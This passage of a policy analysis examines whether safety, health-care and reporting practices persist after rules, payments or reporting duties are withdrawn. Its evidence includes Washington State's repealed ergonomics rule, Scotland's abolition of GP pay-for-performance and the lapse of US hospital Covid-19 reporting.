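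A difference of $1.35 million a year is a serious incentive for a roofing company, although an insurer has an interest in saying that insurance can do the regulator's work. The incentive works because falls are common, cause immediate injury and are easy to trace to an employer. Premiums based on past claims give firms much less reason to control a chemical that causes cancer thirty years later, or to guard against a disaster they have never had. State laws also require most employers to carry this insurance, so the incentive depends partly on the law.

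Concern for reputation can lead firms to limit harms that no insurer covers. Joel Waldfogel of the University of Minnesota, also on the panel, thought that consumers, especially younger ones, would pay more for greener products. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) looked for reputational pressure at 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, interviewing about 70 managers, regulators, activists and others. On average, the mills discharged 37% of the water pollutants their permits allowed. Managers spoke of needing a "social licence", meaning acceptance by their neighbours and the wider public, as well as a legal one. One mill spent $13 million on odour control that no law required, and complaints fell from over 300 a year to about 50.

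Two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and agencies, performed very differently. The better one stood on a city waterfront, in view of downtown offices and several environmental groups. The other, the main employer in a remote company town, did worse even though its parent company seemed to have more money. Two mills are weak evidence, and Gunningham and colleagues thought that managers' attitudes also mattered, but the contrast fits what the managers said about location.

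The same research shows the limits of reputational pressure. Neighbours can smell sulphur and see steam, but they can't detect most toxic discharges without help from scientists or disclosure laws. Boycotts do little to companies without a consumer brand. Cost is also a limit. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on a mill in Canton, North Carolina, cutting its chlorinated discharges far below what the EPA eventually required, then sold the mill in 1999 after pulp prices had fallen. The social licence also depended partly on legal rights. In New Zealand, a planning law let residents challenge a mill's permit, and one mill faced 169 submissions. None of the 14 mills was operating after a repeal. If a repeal took away such rights, the neighbours would lose much of their leverage.

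Smaller firms face less of this social pressure. Interviews with the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, reported in *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, found that it was generally weak and that ordinary regulation remained essential. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) reached a similarly cautious conclusion about trucking in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*.

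Concern for their reputations didn't stop large polluters from seeking regulatory relief when it was easy to get. In March 2025 the American government invited companies to request exemptions from parts of the Clean Air Act by email. It then exempted more than 180 facilities for two years, according to *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026). Some of the paused rules were updates that would have tightened existing limits, so an exemption didn't necessarily mean that a plant switched off any pollution controls. But the requests suggest that many executives thought the savings were worth the risk of bad publicity.

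### American railroads after 1980

Defenders of deregulation often cite the railroads as proof that firms will look after safety when the government regulates them less. The major freight railroads had more than 11,000 accidents in 1978 and 1,867 in 2013, while the miles they travelled doubled, so accidents per mile fell by roughly 90%. Ellig and McLaughlin, in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, credit about 89% of the fall in the accident rate to the Staggers Act of 1980. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation.

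Deregulation plausibly made American railroads safer. Before 1980 the government controlled freight rates and made it hard to close unprofitable lines. Railroads lost money, some went bankrupt, and many put off maintaining their track. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 freed most rates and made closures easier, so railroads could afford repairs. They also consolidated routes and ran more trains that carried a single cargo from origin to destination, which reduced the dangerous work of switching cars between trains. A railroad pays for much of the damage when its own train derails, so it had good reason to spend some of the new income on safety.

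The 89% figure is less certain than it appears, because the act applied to every major railroad at once and left no comparison group. The larger problem is that the act lifted economic controls, not safety requirements. Federal railroad safety rules roughly quadrupled after 1975, measured by the number of words such as "must" and "prohibited" in the regulations. Ellig and McLaughlin argue that these additional rules did little after 1980, but the railroads still had to obey them. The case therefore can't show what share of a safety gain railroads would have kept without the rules.

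Whether a safety practice outlasts its rule probably depends on how profitable the industry is when the rule is lifted, as well as on what the practice is worth. Struggling railroads neglected their track before 1980 even though derailments cost them money, and other firms short of cash may likewise drop a practice that would pay for itself in the long run.

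## What employers did when workplace safety rules were repealed

Washington State's voters repealed a workplace ergonomics rule in 2003, and researchers at the state's labour department surveyed thousands of employers before, during and after the short time it was on the books. Few repeals of safety rules are documented this well. Still, it is hard to tell whether employers acted because of the rule, since some would have made the same changes anyway and others may have told the regulator about changes they never made.

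### The Washington ergonomics rule

Ergonomics means fitting jobs to workers' bodies, mostly to prevent back strain, tendinitis and similar injuries. Workers in Washington State had more than 50,000 such injuries a year. From the 1980s the state's Department of Labor and Industries tried persuasion, offering employers training, workshops and visits from consultants. In the 1990s it also cited 5 to 10 employers a year under their general duty to keep a safe workplace. The department surveyed about 5,000 employers in 1998, and 60% said they had made no effort to control the hazards, according to *Ergonomics and Regulatory Politics* (Silverstein, 2007), a history by a former department official. Even among employers who recognised the hazards in their own workplaces, 40% had done nothing.

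About 40% of employers were making some effort before there was any specific rule. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries concluded that persuasion was useful but not sufficient, and adopted a rule in May 2000. Its *Permanent Rules* (2000) listed 14 signs of a risky job, such as working with the hands above the head for more than two hours a day. An employer with such jobs had to teach the workers about the risks, analyse the jobs, and reduce any serious hazards as far as was technologically and economically feasible. It had to try changes to tools, loads and workstations first, and could use measures that relied on workers' behaviour, such as lifting in teams, only for any remaining hazard. Large employers in twelve high-risk industries, including house-building, sawmills and nursing homes, had to finish the analysis by July 2002 and reduce the hazards by July 2003. The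 smallest firms had until July 2006.

The department never enforced the ergonomics rule. In March 2002 a panel of outside experts told Governor Gary Locke that the preparations were adequate, but he postponed enforcement by two years. That moved the first deadline to July 2004 and the first penalties to July 2005, according to ISHN's *Governor delays ergo enforcement for two years* (2002). A builders' association then raised $1.4 million for a repeal campaign, ISHN later reported, and voters repealed the rule in November 2003 by 53.5% to 46.5%.

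Michael Foley and colleagues at the department surveyed employers again in 2001, 2003 and 2005, and published the comparison in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* in 2009.

| Survey | State of the rule | What employers reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | No specific rule | 60% making no effort |
| 2001 | Adopted, with the first deadline a year away | More employers taking steps, but workers' exposure to hazards unchanged |
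| 2003 | Enforcement postponed, then rule repealed late in the year | Less exposure than in 1998 in the most dangerous industries |
| 2005 | Repealed | More exposure than in 2003, and the rise in employers taking steps reversed |

The 2001 results come from *Impact of the Washington State ergonomics rule on worker exposures* (2003), by Foley and Barbara Silverstein, a researcher at the department. They measured exposure by the time workers spent on each of 15 tasks. Exposure fell after employers took steps to reduce it, which makes sense because an employer has to study a job and buy equipment before the work gets easier. Foley and colleagues concluded that employers stopped prioritizing these hazards when they no longer expected the state to enforce the rule.

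Reuters Health reported the direction of these changes but no percentages, so we can't calculate the share of the gain that was kept. It was evidently below 1. If the proportion of employers making an effort fell all the way back to about 40%, the share for that practice was 0. If it lost half of the earlier rise, the share was 0.5, and one could fairly call either a reversal. Carlan, Szymanski and colleagues (2022) wrote more mildly in *The Path from Survey Development to Knowledge Activism* that the improvements "did not continue" after the repeal, but they were describing the same research, so their account isn't a second piece of evidence.

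### Did employers act because of the rule?

Large firms in the most dangerous industries faced the earliest deadlines, and Foley and colleagues found that these firms were well on the way to reducing hazards by 2003, as one would expect if the rule was driving them. But these firms also had the most injuries to prevent, and the department's 26 demonstration projects and hundreds of workshops may have helped. After the vote, Locke promised to continue the education and outreach. If he kept that promise, education and outreach without the rule weren't enough to stop the hazards from rising again.

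The timing fits less well, because exposure fell between 2001 and 2003 even though employers knew from March 2002 that they would face no penalties for more than three years. Perhaps firms had already ordered equipment or redesigned jobs. Reuters Health described the number of employers taking steps as rising only until 2001, so firms may have made fewer new efforts once the governor postponed enforcement, while earlier efforts were still reducing exposure in 2003. If so, the postponement caused some of the damage blamed on the repeal.

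A more serious worry is that employers were reporting on themselves to the agency that would later fine them. A manager has a reason to report fewer hazards and more precautions while a rule is pending. That reason disappears after the repeal, so the answers could change back without any change in working conditions, and this alone could produce the pattern in the table. Training has the opposite effect, because managers who have learned to recognise awkward postures will probably report more of them, and it is hard to know which effect was larger. Foley and colleagues also worked for the agency that wrote the rule, and they compared Washington only with its own past. The American house-building boom of 2004 and 2005 may have increased exposure on building sites regardless of the law.

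A background trend is less likely to account for the results here than in most cases. The rate of claims for these injuries fell slowly through the 1980s and 1990s. In EHS Today's *Ergonomics* (2004), Erin Shannon of the builders' association credited employers' voluntary programmes with a 26% fall in ergonomic injuries. Such steady improvement might explain why hazards declined up to 2003, but not why they then increased.

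The rule probably changed what many employers did, and much of that change probably disappeared after the repeal. The surveys can't support a more precise conclusion.

### Why so little held the practice in place

Washington's employers had little reason to keep their precautions in case the rule came back under a new governor. The repeal barred the department from adopting a similar rule unless the federal government required it, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report I 841* (2003). Congress had already rescinded a federal ergonomics rule in 2001 and forbidden OSHA to issue a substantially similar one.

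The general duty remained in force, and the department went back to citing employers under it. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that it could. But at the 1990s rate of 5 to 10 citations a year, in a state with about 200,000 businesses, the average employer's chance of being cited in a given year was at most about 1 in 20,000. Federal OSHA also used this power sparingly. In 2002 and 2003 it carried out 1,474 inspections related to ergonomics and issued 12 general-duty citations for ergonomic hazards.

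The reversal is hard to reconcile with the claim that ergonomics pays for itself, since firms should have kept measures that were good for business. Foley told Reuters Health that such measures can cut compensation claims and costs by about half, and employers who took steps generally reported fewer injuries and better morale. Part of the explanation is probably that much of the benefit went to other people. The department estimated that the rule's benefits to society would outweigh its costs by more than four to one, but a large part of that benefit goes to workers who avoid back injuries, while employers pay for equipment such as hoists. Nearly all employers also insured through a single state fund, so a firm's savings depended on how closely its premiums followed its own claims.

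Shannon, by contrast, argued that businesses would already have made the changes if they had been economically feasible. One slaughterhouse put its cost at $25 million and threatened to move to Idaho. Shannon's argument assumes that managers had looked into whether the changes were feasible, and many probably hadn't. Michael Silverstein, then assistant director of the department, blamed a "small group of employers" who wouldn't reduce hazards unless a rule forced them to. But his own department's finding that 60% had made no effort suggests that the group wasn't small.

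The kind of equipment matters too. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering changes prevented more injuries than other approaches, particularly when they worked without anyone at the site having to decide to use them. A fixed machine guard protects the operator automatically, but a patient hoist in a nursing home helps only if someone fetches it, on a shift with enough staff to spare the time. A nursing home can therefore keep its hoist after a repeal and still go back to lifting by hand. Builders also have to set up their equipment again at every new site. For both reasons, money already spent on ergonomics probably preserves less of the practice than money spent on ventilation or machine guards.

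Governor Jay Inslee of Washington signed a law on 20 April 2023 that lifted the state's ban on ergonomics rules, according to Safety+Health's *Washington state's ergonomics bill now law*. The new power is much narrower than the old rule, because the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries may adopt only one rule in any 12 months, and each rule may cover only a single industry or insurance risk class whose workers claim for musculoskeletal injuries at least twice as often as the state average. The department chose airline ground crews, whose claim rate is more than ten times the average, for the first rule and warehouses that pack online orders for the second. The law allowed the first rule to take effect from 1 July 2026, but in August 2026, more than twenty years after the repeal, the department still had no date for it. Other states that repeal a rule may also find it hard to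 restore.

### Two federal rules halted early

In November 2021 OSHA issued an emergency rule that required employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. The Supreme Court blocked the rule on 13 January 2022, three days after OSHA began enforcing parts of it. As in Washington, employers had mostly been acting in anticipation of a rule.

In November 2021, while the rule was still in the courts, the consultancy Willis Towers Watson surveyed 543 American employers about their plans. It found that 18% already required vaccination, 7% planned to require it regardless of the rule, and 32% planned to require it only if the rule took effect. On those answers, 57% of employers would have had a mandate with the rule and 25% without it. The share of the gain kept after the Court's decision would therefore be 0, as the compliance inequality predicts. Employers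 stated these intentions during a heated political argument, and some surely changed their minds. Still, when asked directly, more than half of those with a mandate or a plan for one said the rule was their reason.

Large companies responded differently to the ruling. Within a week, Starbucks dropped its plan to require its roughly 228,000 American employees to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. General Electric suspended its requirement. United Airlines kept its mandate, but had announced it in August 2021, a month before President Biden announced the federal rule, so it belongs in the baseline and doesn't count as persistence. Citigroup is a better example of a firm that carried on. It adopted its mandate partly because of a separate order covering federal contractors, and still held its staff to a January deadline after a court blocked that order in December 2021. Nearly all of them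 had complied by the deadline, so the bank had already borne most of the burden.

Vaccination also shows that an outcome can outlast the practice that produced it. A worker who got vaccinated in December because of the rule was still vaccinated in February, even if the employer had dropped its mandate, whereas weekly testing had no lasting effect.

Mine operators got a reprieve at a similar stage. In April 2024 the Mine Safety and Health Administration roughly halved the limit on workers' exposure to silica, a dust that scars the lungs, to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Coal mines had until 14 April 2025 to comply, but days before that date the agency paused enforcement against them. The older, looser limits still applied, so the pause spared mines a stricter limit they had been preparing for. It is weak evidence of whether they would abandon a limit they were already meeting. The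 new rule would also have required operators to sample the air for silica themselves. With that duty on hold, outsiders can't easily distinguish a mine that went ahead with better dust controls from one that cancelled its order for them, much as CISA could no longer monitor chemical plants when its programme lapsed.

### How long the effect of an inspection lasts

Repeals are rare, but inspectors visit workplaces every day. Employers' behavior after these visits is evidence of how much enforcement matters and how quickly its effect fades.

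California's regulator picked some workplaces for safety inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same three researchers, studied a federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random. It estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9%.

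Choosing workplaces at random matters because inspectors usually go where there has been trouble, and a workplace that has just had a bad year tends to improve anyway. Foley, Fan and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, matched ten years of Washington's inspection and consultation records with injury claims and also concluded that enforcement reduced claims. Their result is more likely to include improvement that would have happened anyway, but it is in the same direction as the randomised results.

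In *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2021) looked directly at whether firms keep up the particular precaution an inspector demanded, which a fall in average injuries doesn't show. They followed manufacturing plants that OSHA had cited between 1992 and 2002 for a serious breach of any of 91 common standards, and checked whether inspectors cited the same plant under the same standard again within ten years.

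OSHA's official figures understate how often plants repeat violations. Of the 942,193 violations that OSHA cited at manufacturing plants in the states it covers directly from 1992 to 2012, it classed only 1.5% as repeats and about 0.4% as failures to fix an earlier problem. But OSHA sends safety specialists to some plants and industrial hygienists, who are trained to measure things like fumes and noise, to others, so a plant whose air quality has slipped can still pass a visit from a safety specialist. When Mendeloff and colleagues counted only visits by the right kind of inspector, they found considerably higher rates of re-violation for some standards. Even the right kind of inspector misses many violations. In an earlier study by Mendeloff, a panel of inspectors thought that a visit the day before an accident would have caught over 80% of machine-guarding violations, but only 20% to 50%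 of most other types.

Standards with higher initial penalties tended to have more re-violations, the opposite of what the compliance inequality predicts. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that inspectors look harder for breaches they consider serious. If so, the figures partly reflect where inspectors look, and a standard may have few recorded re-violations because nobody checks it.

Older studies reviewed by Mendeloff and colleagues found that a second OSHA inspection of a manufacturing plant turned up about half as many violations as the first, with little further improvement after that. David Weil found much smaller effects at large construction firms. A repair to a factory machine lasts for some time, but a builder has to deal with hazards again at each new site. This fits the Washington results well, since house-building and concrete work were among the industries where hazards fell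 under the rule and rose again after its repeal.

None of these studies measures persistence after a repeal. The law remained in force throughout, and a firm that OSHA had already cited could face a higher penalty if inspectors caught it again. The studies are a better guide to what happens when a law stays in place but isn't enforced. If a regulator quietly stopped inspecting, the plants it had visited most recently would probably stay somewhat safer for several years, with injuries rising gradually as equipment wore out and managers left. Injuries could rise faster if the regulator announced the end of inspections, because firms would know that inspectors weren't coming back.

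## What stopped in health care when payments and reporting duties ended

The Washington surveys relied on what employers told their regulator. Family doctors in Britain provide better evidence, because their computers routinely store every blood test and prescription. In 2016 Scotland stopped paying its doctors to meet a long list of targets while England went on paying, and both countries kept measuring performance for three more years. The results bear on two questions that the workplace cases left open: which tasks people drop first, and whether they can end up doing a task less after a period of outside pressure than they did before it.

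### Scotland's natural experiment

The Quality and Outcomes Framework began across the UK in 2004. It paid general practices, most of them small doctor-owned firms under contract to the National Health Service, based on the proportion of their patients who received particular kinds of care. The scheme initially supplied 20% to 25% of a practice's income, according to Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*. That share of income later shrank, but the scheme still gave doctors a far stronger incentive than Washington's employers ever had.

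Scotland abolished the scheme in April 2016 to cut paperwork and free doctors' time for patients. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) tracked 16 measures of care that Scotland and England had defined in the same way. The data initially covered 979 Scottish practices with 5.6 million patients and 7,921 English practices with 56 million. They included three yearly readings from before the abolition and three from after.

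The method, a controlled interrupted time series, extends Scotland's earlier trend to estimate where a measure would have been if nothing had changed, then takes the gap between that projection and the actual figure. It does the same for England and subtracts the English gap from the Scottish one. If Scotland ended up 15 points below its projected trend and England 2 points below its own, the estimated effect of the abolition would be a fall of 13 points.

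| Measure (share of patients) | Scotland 2013–14 | Scotland 2018–19 | Difference from expected after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | 64.9% | 24.3% | −40.2 points |
| Foot screening in diabetes | 80.0% | 64.4% | −22.8 points |
| Blood pressure controlled, peripheral arterial disease | 85.3% | 69.0% | −18.5 points |
| Blood pressure controlled, hypertension | 79.0% | 65.2% | −13.7 points |
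| Blood sugar within the loosest of three limits, diabetes | 78.2% | 75.6% | −5.0 points |
| Flu vaccination, coronary heart disease | 82.1% | 74.6% | −3.2 points (not significant) |
| Anti-clotting drugs, coronary heart disease | 91.7% | 90.1% | −1.4 points (not significant) |

After one year, 12 of the 16 measures were significantly lower than expected, and after three years, 10 were. Blood pressure control fell by 12.7 to 18.5 points across five conditions, counting only the stricter of the two targets for diabetes. By the third year, none of the four flu vaccination measures differed significantly from expected levels.

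Vaccination among Scots with heart disease fell by more than seven points after the payments ended, but ending the payments may not have caused the fall. Vaccination had already been falling by 1.2 points a year, and once Morales and colleagues allowed for that trend and compared Scotland with England, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

Three readings are weak evidence of a trend, and the 16 measures lean towards heart disease. But Scotland abolished the whole scheme at once instead of picking out measures that doctors no longer needed, so the case has the same advantage as the accidental lapse of the chemical-security programme.

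Withdrawing a payment is different from repealing a law. Both remove a financial loss from the compliance inequality, since a medical practice that skips a task loses the payment just as a plant that breaks a rule pays a fine. But a doctor who skipped a foot examination in 2015 broke no law, and after 2016 the same doctor still answered to a professional regulator and could be sued for negligence. Those pressures should make medical care more persistent than most safety practices are after a repeal. However, the Scottish government had told doctors that the paperwork was a burden, so some of what stopped was supposed to stop.

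### Lost records and lost care

The apparent collapse in mental health care planning shows only that practices less often ticked a box confirming they had agreed a care plan with the patient. Payment didn't depend on evidence that the plan was complete or good. Some doctors who stopped ticking the box in 2016 were presumably still planning their patients' care, and some who had ticked it earlier had probably done little planning.

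The blood pressure measure has a similar problem. It counts only readings entered in a coded field, but a nurse can also type a reading into the notes. Ho and colleagues point out that the scheme also treated patients with no coded reading as having high blood pressure. If a practice measured everyone's blood pressure but coded fewer of the readings, its score for controlling blood pressure would fall.

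Prescriptions and laboratory results enter the record automatically, so Morales and colleagues gave most weight to treatments and blood sugar, where the falls were small. They concluded that ending the payments probably did slight harm to actual care. The blood sugar figures combine poor control with missed tests, because an untested patient counted as a failure, though a missed test is still a real loss of care.

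That conclusion seems right for drugs and vaccines. It is less certain for foot screening, where someone has to check the patient's sensation and pulses and then classify the risk of an ulcer. Tasks like this take the most time and leave the least reliable records, so the fall could mean that doctors stopped doing the examination or only that they stopped recording it. Figures on ulcers and amputations would help show which happened.

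The payments had also distorted the records. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings taken at other times of the year, and tended to be right at the target, according to research that Ho and colleagues cite. Part of the later decline may just reflect more accurate recording.

Health officials in Tower Hamlets, east London, let practices leave the English scheme without losing money and join a local one with fewer targets. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) found in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* that 29 of the 36 practices left. The practices that left had an average score of 88.5% afterwards, compared with 94.2% for the seven that stayed. On one measure, reviewing patients after a new cancer diagnosis, practices that left scored 80% and those that stayed scored 97%.

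But the scheme let practices exclude patients they judged unsuitable. Counting those patients eliminated a 17-point gap in the cancer scores, which became 62% for practices that stayed and 63% for those that left. The gap apparently arose because practices still in the scheme had excluded more people. (The Scottish study counted such patients.) Scores in Tower Hamlets also fell on the five studied measures that the local scheme still paid for, so some of the decline probably came from the disruption of changing schemes. The practices also chose whether to leave, which makes the comparison weaker than the Scottish one.

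### What happened when England dropped single payments

England kept its scheme but removed payments for particular tasks over the years. Morales and colleagues describe three studies of these withdrawals, whose findings seem at first to disagree. Kontopantelis and colleagues (2014) followed eight measures for up to six years after the payments ended and found no decline. But doctors were still earning money indirectly for seven of the eight. For example, practices were no longer paid for measuring blood pressure in heart patients, but they still had to measure it to be paid for controlling it.

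Minchin and colleagues (2018) examined 12 measures that England dropped in 2014, and all 12 fell within a year. The falls were generally largest for measures based on doctors recording that they had given health advice, another task that appears in the data only if someone enters it.

The third study is about screening patients for problem drinking, which England paid for from 2008 to 2015. O'Donnell and colleagues (2020) found no benefit from the payment while it lasted and a rapid decline to below the 2008 level after it ended. Because there was no gain, we can't calculate what share of it was kept. If the screening figures reflect what doctors did, patients ended up worse off than if the payment had never been offered.

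This may not be typical. Ho and colleagues gathered 30 studies of the British scheme and worked out how far each measure departed from its earlier trend when payment began and when it ended. The table gives the median changes after three years.

| Type of task | After payment began | After payment ended |
|---|---|---|
| Complex processes, such as foot or eye screening | +10.1 points | −46.1 points |
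| Simple processes, such as recording blood pressure | +0.6 points | −18.0 points |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | −0.7 points | −12.7 points |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.2 points | −2.8 points |

The table's two columns mostly cover different measures, so the losses in one shouldn't be compared directly with the gains in the other, although the losses look far larger for everything except treatment. Some of the tasks that England stopped paying for, such as advising women with epilepsy before pregnancy, had hardly appeared in the records before the scheme. For those tasks, a huge fall may mean that doctors went back to not writing the advice down.

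The reviewers also matched 14 groups of measures that had data on both the start and end of payment. Recorded quality rose by a median of 3.8 points in the first year of payment, but by the third year it was only 1.4 points above the earlier trend. After payment ended, it fell by 3.9 points and stayed at that lower level. The share of the gain kept is therefore about 0 if measured against the first-year gain, and about −1.8 if measured against the third-year gain. The same data can be read as showing that recorded quality returned to where it started or that it fell well below that level.

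The difference depends on what would have happened without the scheme. Care for long-term illness was already improving before 2004 because of clinical guidelines and professional education, and the lower figure is based on the assumption that it would have continued improving at the same pace. The improvement might have slowed anyway as scores approached 100%. A share near 0 is the safer reading. However, half of the 31 withdrawn measures in the review appear to come from the Scottish study, so the review adds less new evidence than its size suggests.

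In the same study, how far a measure fell after payment ended had no detectable relation to its level just before. On this evidence, near-universal compliance is a poor guide to whether people will continue a practice, yet officials often retire a target because nearly everyone meets it, assuming that the practice has become routine.

### Whether pressure weakens people's own motives

The simple compliance model doesn't explain a share below 0, because it predicts that a practice will return to its baseline but not fall below it. The usual proposed explanation is crowding out, in which paying or forcing people to do something weakens their own motive to do it. If that motive doesn't recover when the pressure ends, people follow the practice less than they did at the start.

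The best-known evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with children whose parents collected them late. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that after four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres rose over the next few weeks to roughly double their earlier level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but for the remaining four weeks of observation, late pick-ups stayed as high as they had been under the fine. There was no such rise at the other four centres, which never introduced a fine.

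Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. In the first, which is crowding out in the proper sense, parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Removing the fine didn't bring back the guilt.

In the second explanation, parents learned from the fine how the centre would treat lateness. Before it, they didn't know what the centre would do to a parent who was always late, and they may have feared it would expel the child. When the fine was set at 10 shekels, they learned that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after it was removed. This explanation doesn't require any change in motive. It also gives a different prediction for regulation, since firms would learn from a large penalty that the regulator is serious and from a trivial one that it isn't. The experiment can't separate the two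 explanations because every centre charged the same small fine. Four weeks is also a short time for concluding that a norm has permanently disappeared.

Later tests have had mixed results. Holmås, Kjerstad, Lurås and colleagues (2010), in *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-social Motivation?*, studied Norwegian fines on owners of long-term care institutions who were slow to take patients from hospital. When a change in the areas served by two large hospitals removed the fines for some owners, the delays got shorter. This supports the idea that fines can backfire, this time in organisations rather than among parents, but here the harm seems to have ended when the fines did. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2014), in *Rewarding Volunteers*, offered American blood donors gift cards worth $5 to $15. More people gave blood while the offer lasted, and there was no long-term effect in either direction.

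Ho and colleagues suggest that payment may have reduced doctors' internal motivation to keep quality up. They point to two randomised trials, of blood pressure care in the United States and of chlamydia testing in Australia, in which improvements under payment didn't last once it ended. But one would expect a return to the starting point even if doctors' motivation hadn't changed. Only a fall below the starting point would suggest that payment had weakened it, and even that could have other explanations. Practices had reorganised their work around the payment scheme, possibly at the expense of other efforts to improve care, so those efforts weren't there to take over when the scheme ended. The alcohol figures may also reflect a change in coding.

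Ho and colleagues also use "crowding out" to mean that doctors neglected tasks that earned nothing. Among 19 measures that the scheme never paid for, recorded quality was a median of 1.9 points below its earlier trend after three years. This shift of attention should reverse when the payment stops.

Crowding out probably happens, but it is a weak reason to expect firms to be less safe after a repeal than they were before the rule. The parents in Haifa were doing a favour for someone they saw every day. Most firms that face a safety rule are already weighing costs, and have less of this kind of goodwill to lose. Professional staff may be an exception, and Short and Toffel's finding that firms followed through better on commitments made without explicit threats suggests that some firms may be too.

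The effects of training seem to last longer than those of payment, which fits Miller's evidence on hiring. Morales and colleagues cite a trial of alcohol screening in five countries, in which some practices received 12 weeks of payments and others received training and support. Nine months on, only the benefit of training remained. Three of the other studies in which care held up after payments ended had combined the money with wider programmes to improve quality.

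### Six months without a duty to report infections

The change was even more clear-cut for American hospitals. From September 2020, they had to report their Covid-19 patients to the federal government as a condition of taking part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. That duty ended on 30 April 2024 and a broader one began on 1 November, according to *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data* (2024), a briefing by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Reporting was voluntary between those dates.

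CDC made it easy for hospitals to keep reporting COVID-19 data after the requirement ended. *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting* (2024) "strongly encourages" them to do so, and the online forms and upload tools stayed the same. Hospitals had already paid to set up their reporting, so their only ongoing cost was compiling the data.

While reporting was required, the median share of hospitals reporting in each state stayed above 90% from September 2020 to December 2023, according to *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information to Estimate National COVID Hospital Admission Rates*. The nearest figure for the period without the requirement comes from a 2024 survey, taken before the requirement returned. In that survey, 62% of hospitals said they were actively reporting their capacity electronically, according to *Electronic public health reporting among non federal acute care hospitals 2024*,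 a brief by ASTP, the federal health-technology office. No such national system existed before the pandemic, so the baseline is close to 0. If 62% was also the share reporting to CDC, hospitals kept roughly 70% of the gain.

That estimate is rough. The survey asked about bed capacity, not infections. It could have missed hospitals that typed their figures into a web form, and could have included some that reported only to their state. A hospital that calls itself active may also skip weeks. CDC's own material suggests that reporting was less complete than the estimate implies. For its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*, the agency inferred the summer's Covid-19 hospitalisations partly from "a relatively small subset of hospitals" and partly from emergency department visits.

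Massachusetts and Minnesota disappeared from the data almost at once. CDC's *Weekly United States Hospitalization Metrics by Jurisdiction* (2024) shows both missing by the week of 5 to 11 May, and West Virginia dropping in and out over the summer. The hospitals in Massachusetts probably did not all decide independently to stop in the same week. State agencies, hospital associations and software vendors could file on behalf of many hospitals, so a few decisions by these intermediaries may have ended reporting for a whole state. When an intermediary handles a practice for many firms, the practice can persist or lapse at all of them at once, and an average across firms will hide this.

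Hospitals also had good reason to expect the duty to return. The government was taking public comments on a replacement until 10 June and announced the new rule to hospitals on 2 August, so stopping would have saved them a few months of work at most. More hospitals would probably have stopped if the repeal had looked permanent. By late October, just before the deadline, only Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands were still missing from the weekly figures, according to a later version of CDC's notes.

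Even so, a comparison with a third virus, RSV, which causes a common respiratory infection, suggests that the old duty had some lasting effect. Hospitals could also report RSV admissions, but the winter of 2024–25 was the first full season in which all of them did so, according to Lee, Fine and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Respiratory Virus-associated Hospitalizations*. While reporting was voluntary, only a "tiny fraction" reported RSV, and the totals were too low by a factor of perhaps 100, according to Delphi's *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, a guide to the data for forecasters. Hospitals had the same system and staff for reporting RSV as for Covid-19. After years of reporting Covid-19, they were evidently much more willing to continue than to start reporting RSV, though doctors and the public also cared more about Covid-19.

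Voluntary reporting can rise from a low level, as it did in nursing homes. In December 2023, about 97% of them reported their residents' Covid-19 vaccinations, but only 20% voluntarily reported flu vaccinations, according to *Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and Updated COVID-19 Vaccines*. Eleven months later, 59% voluntarily reported flu vaccinations, according to *Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and COVID-19 Vaccines*. A study with no comparison group could mistake a rise that steep for the persistence of a practice after its requirement ended.

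Complete reporting didn't return as soon as the hospitals' duty to report was restored. In March 2025, four months later, fewer than 80% of hospitals were sending complete data in 17 states and Puerto Rico, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025). Hospitals without complete data may still have sent some. Enforcement was also slow. Under CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024), a memorandum from the agency that runs Medicare, a hospital gets an initial warning, then four more letters, one for each further four weeks of incomplete reporting, and then a final 30 days. A hospital that sent nothing from 1 November would have kept its Medicare funding until at least the following April.

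A report also differs from most of the practices in the earlier cases because it mainly benefits the recipient. The hospital already knows how many patients it has. And unlike the vaccinations given under the vaccine-or-test rule, a report soon loses its value, since a health department can learn little about this week from last month's bed count. Duties to pass on information, including reports of AI incidents, are therefore unlikely to persist unless sending it takes almost no effort or money, or the recipient has some other leverage over the sender.

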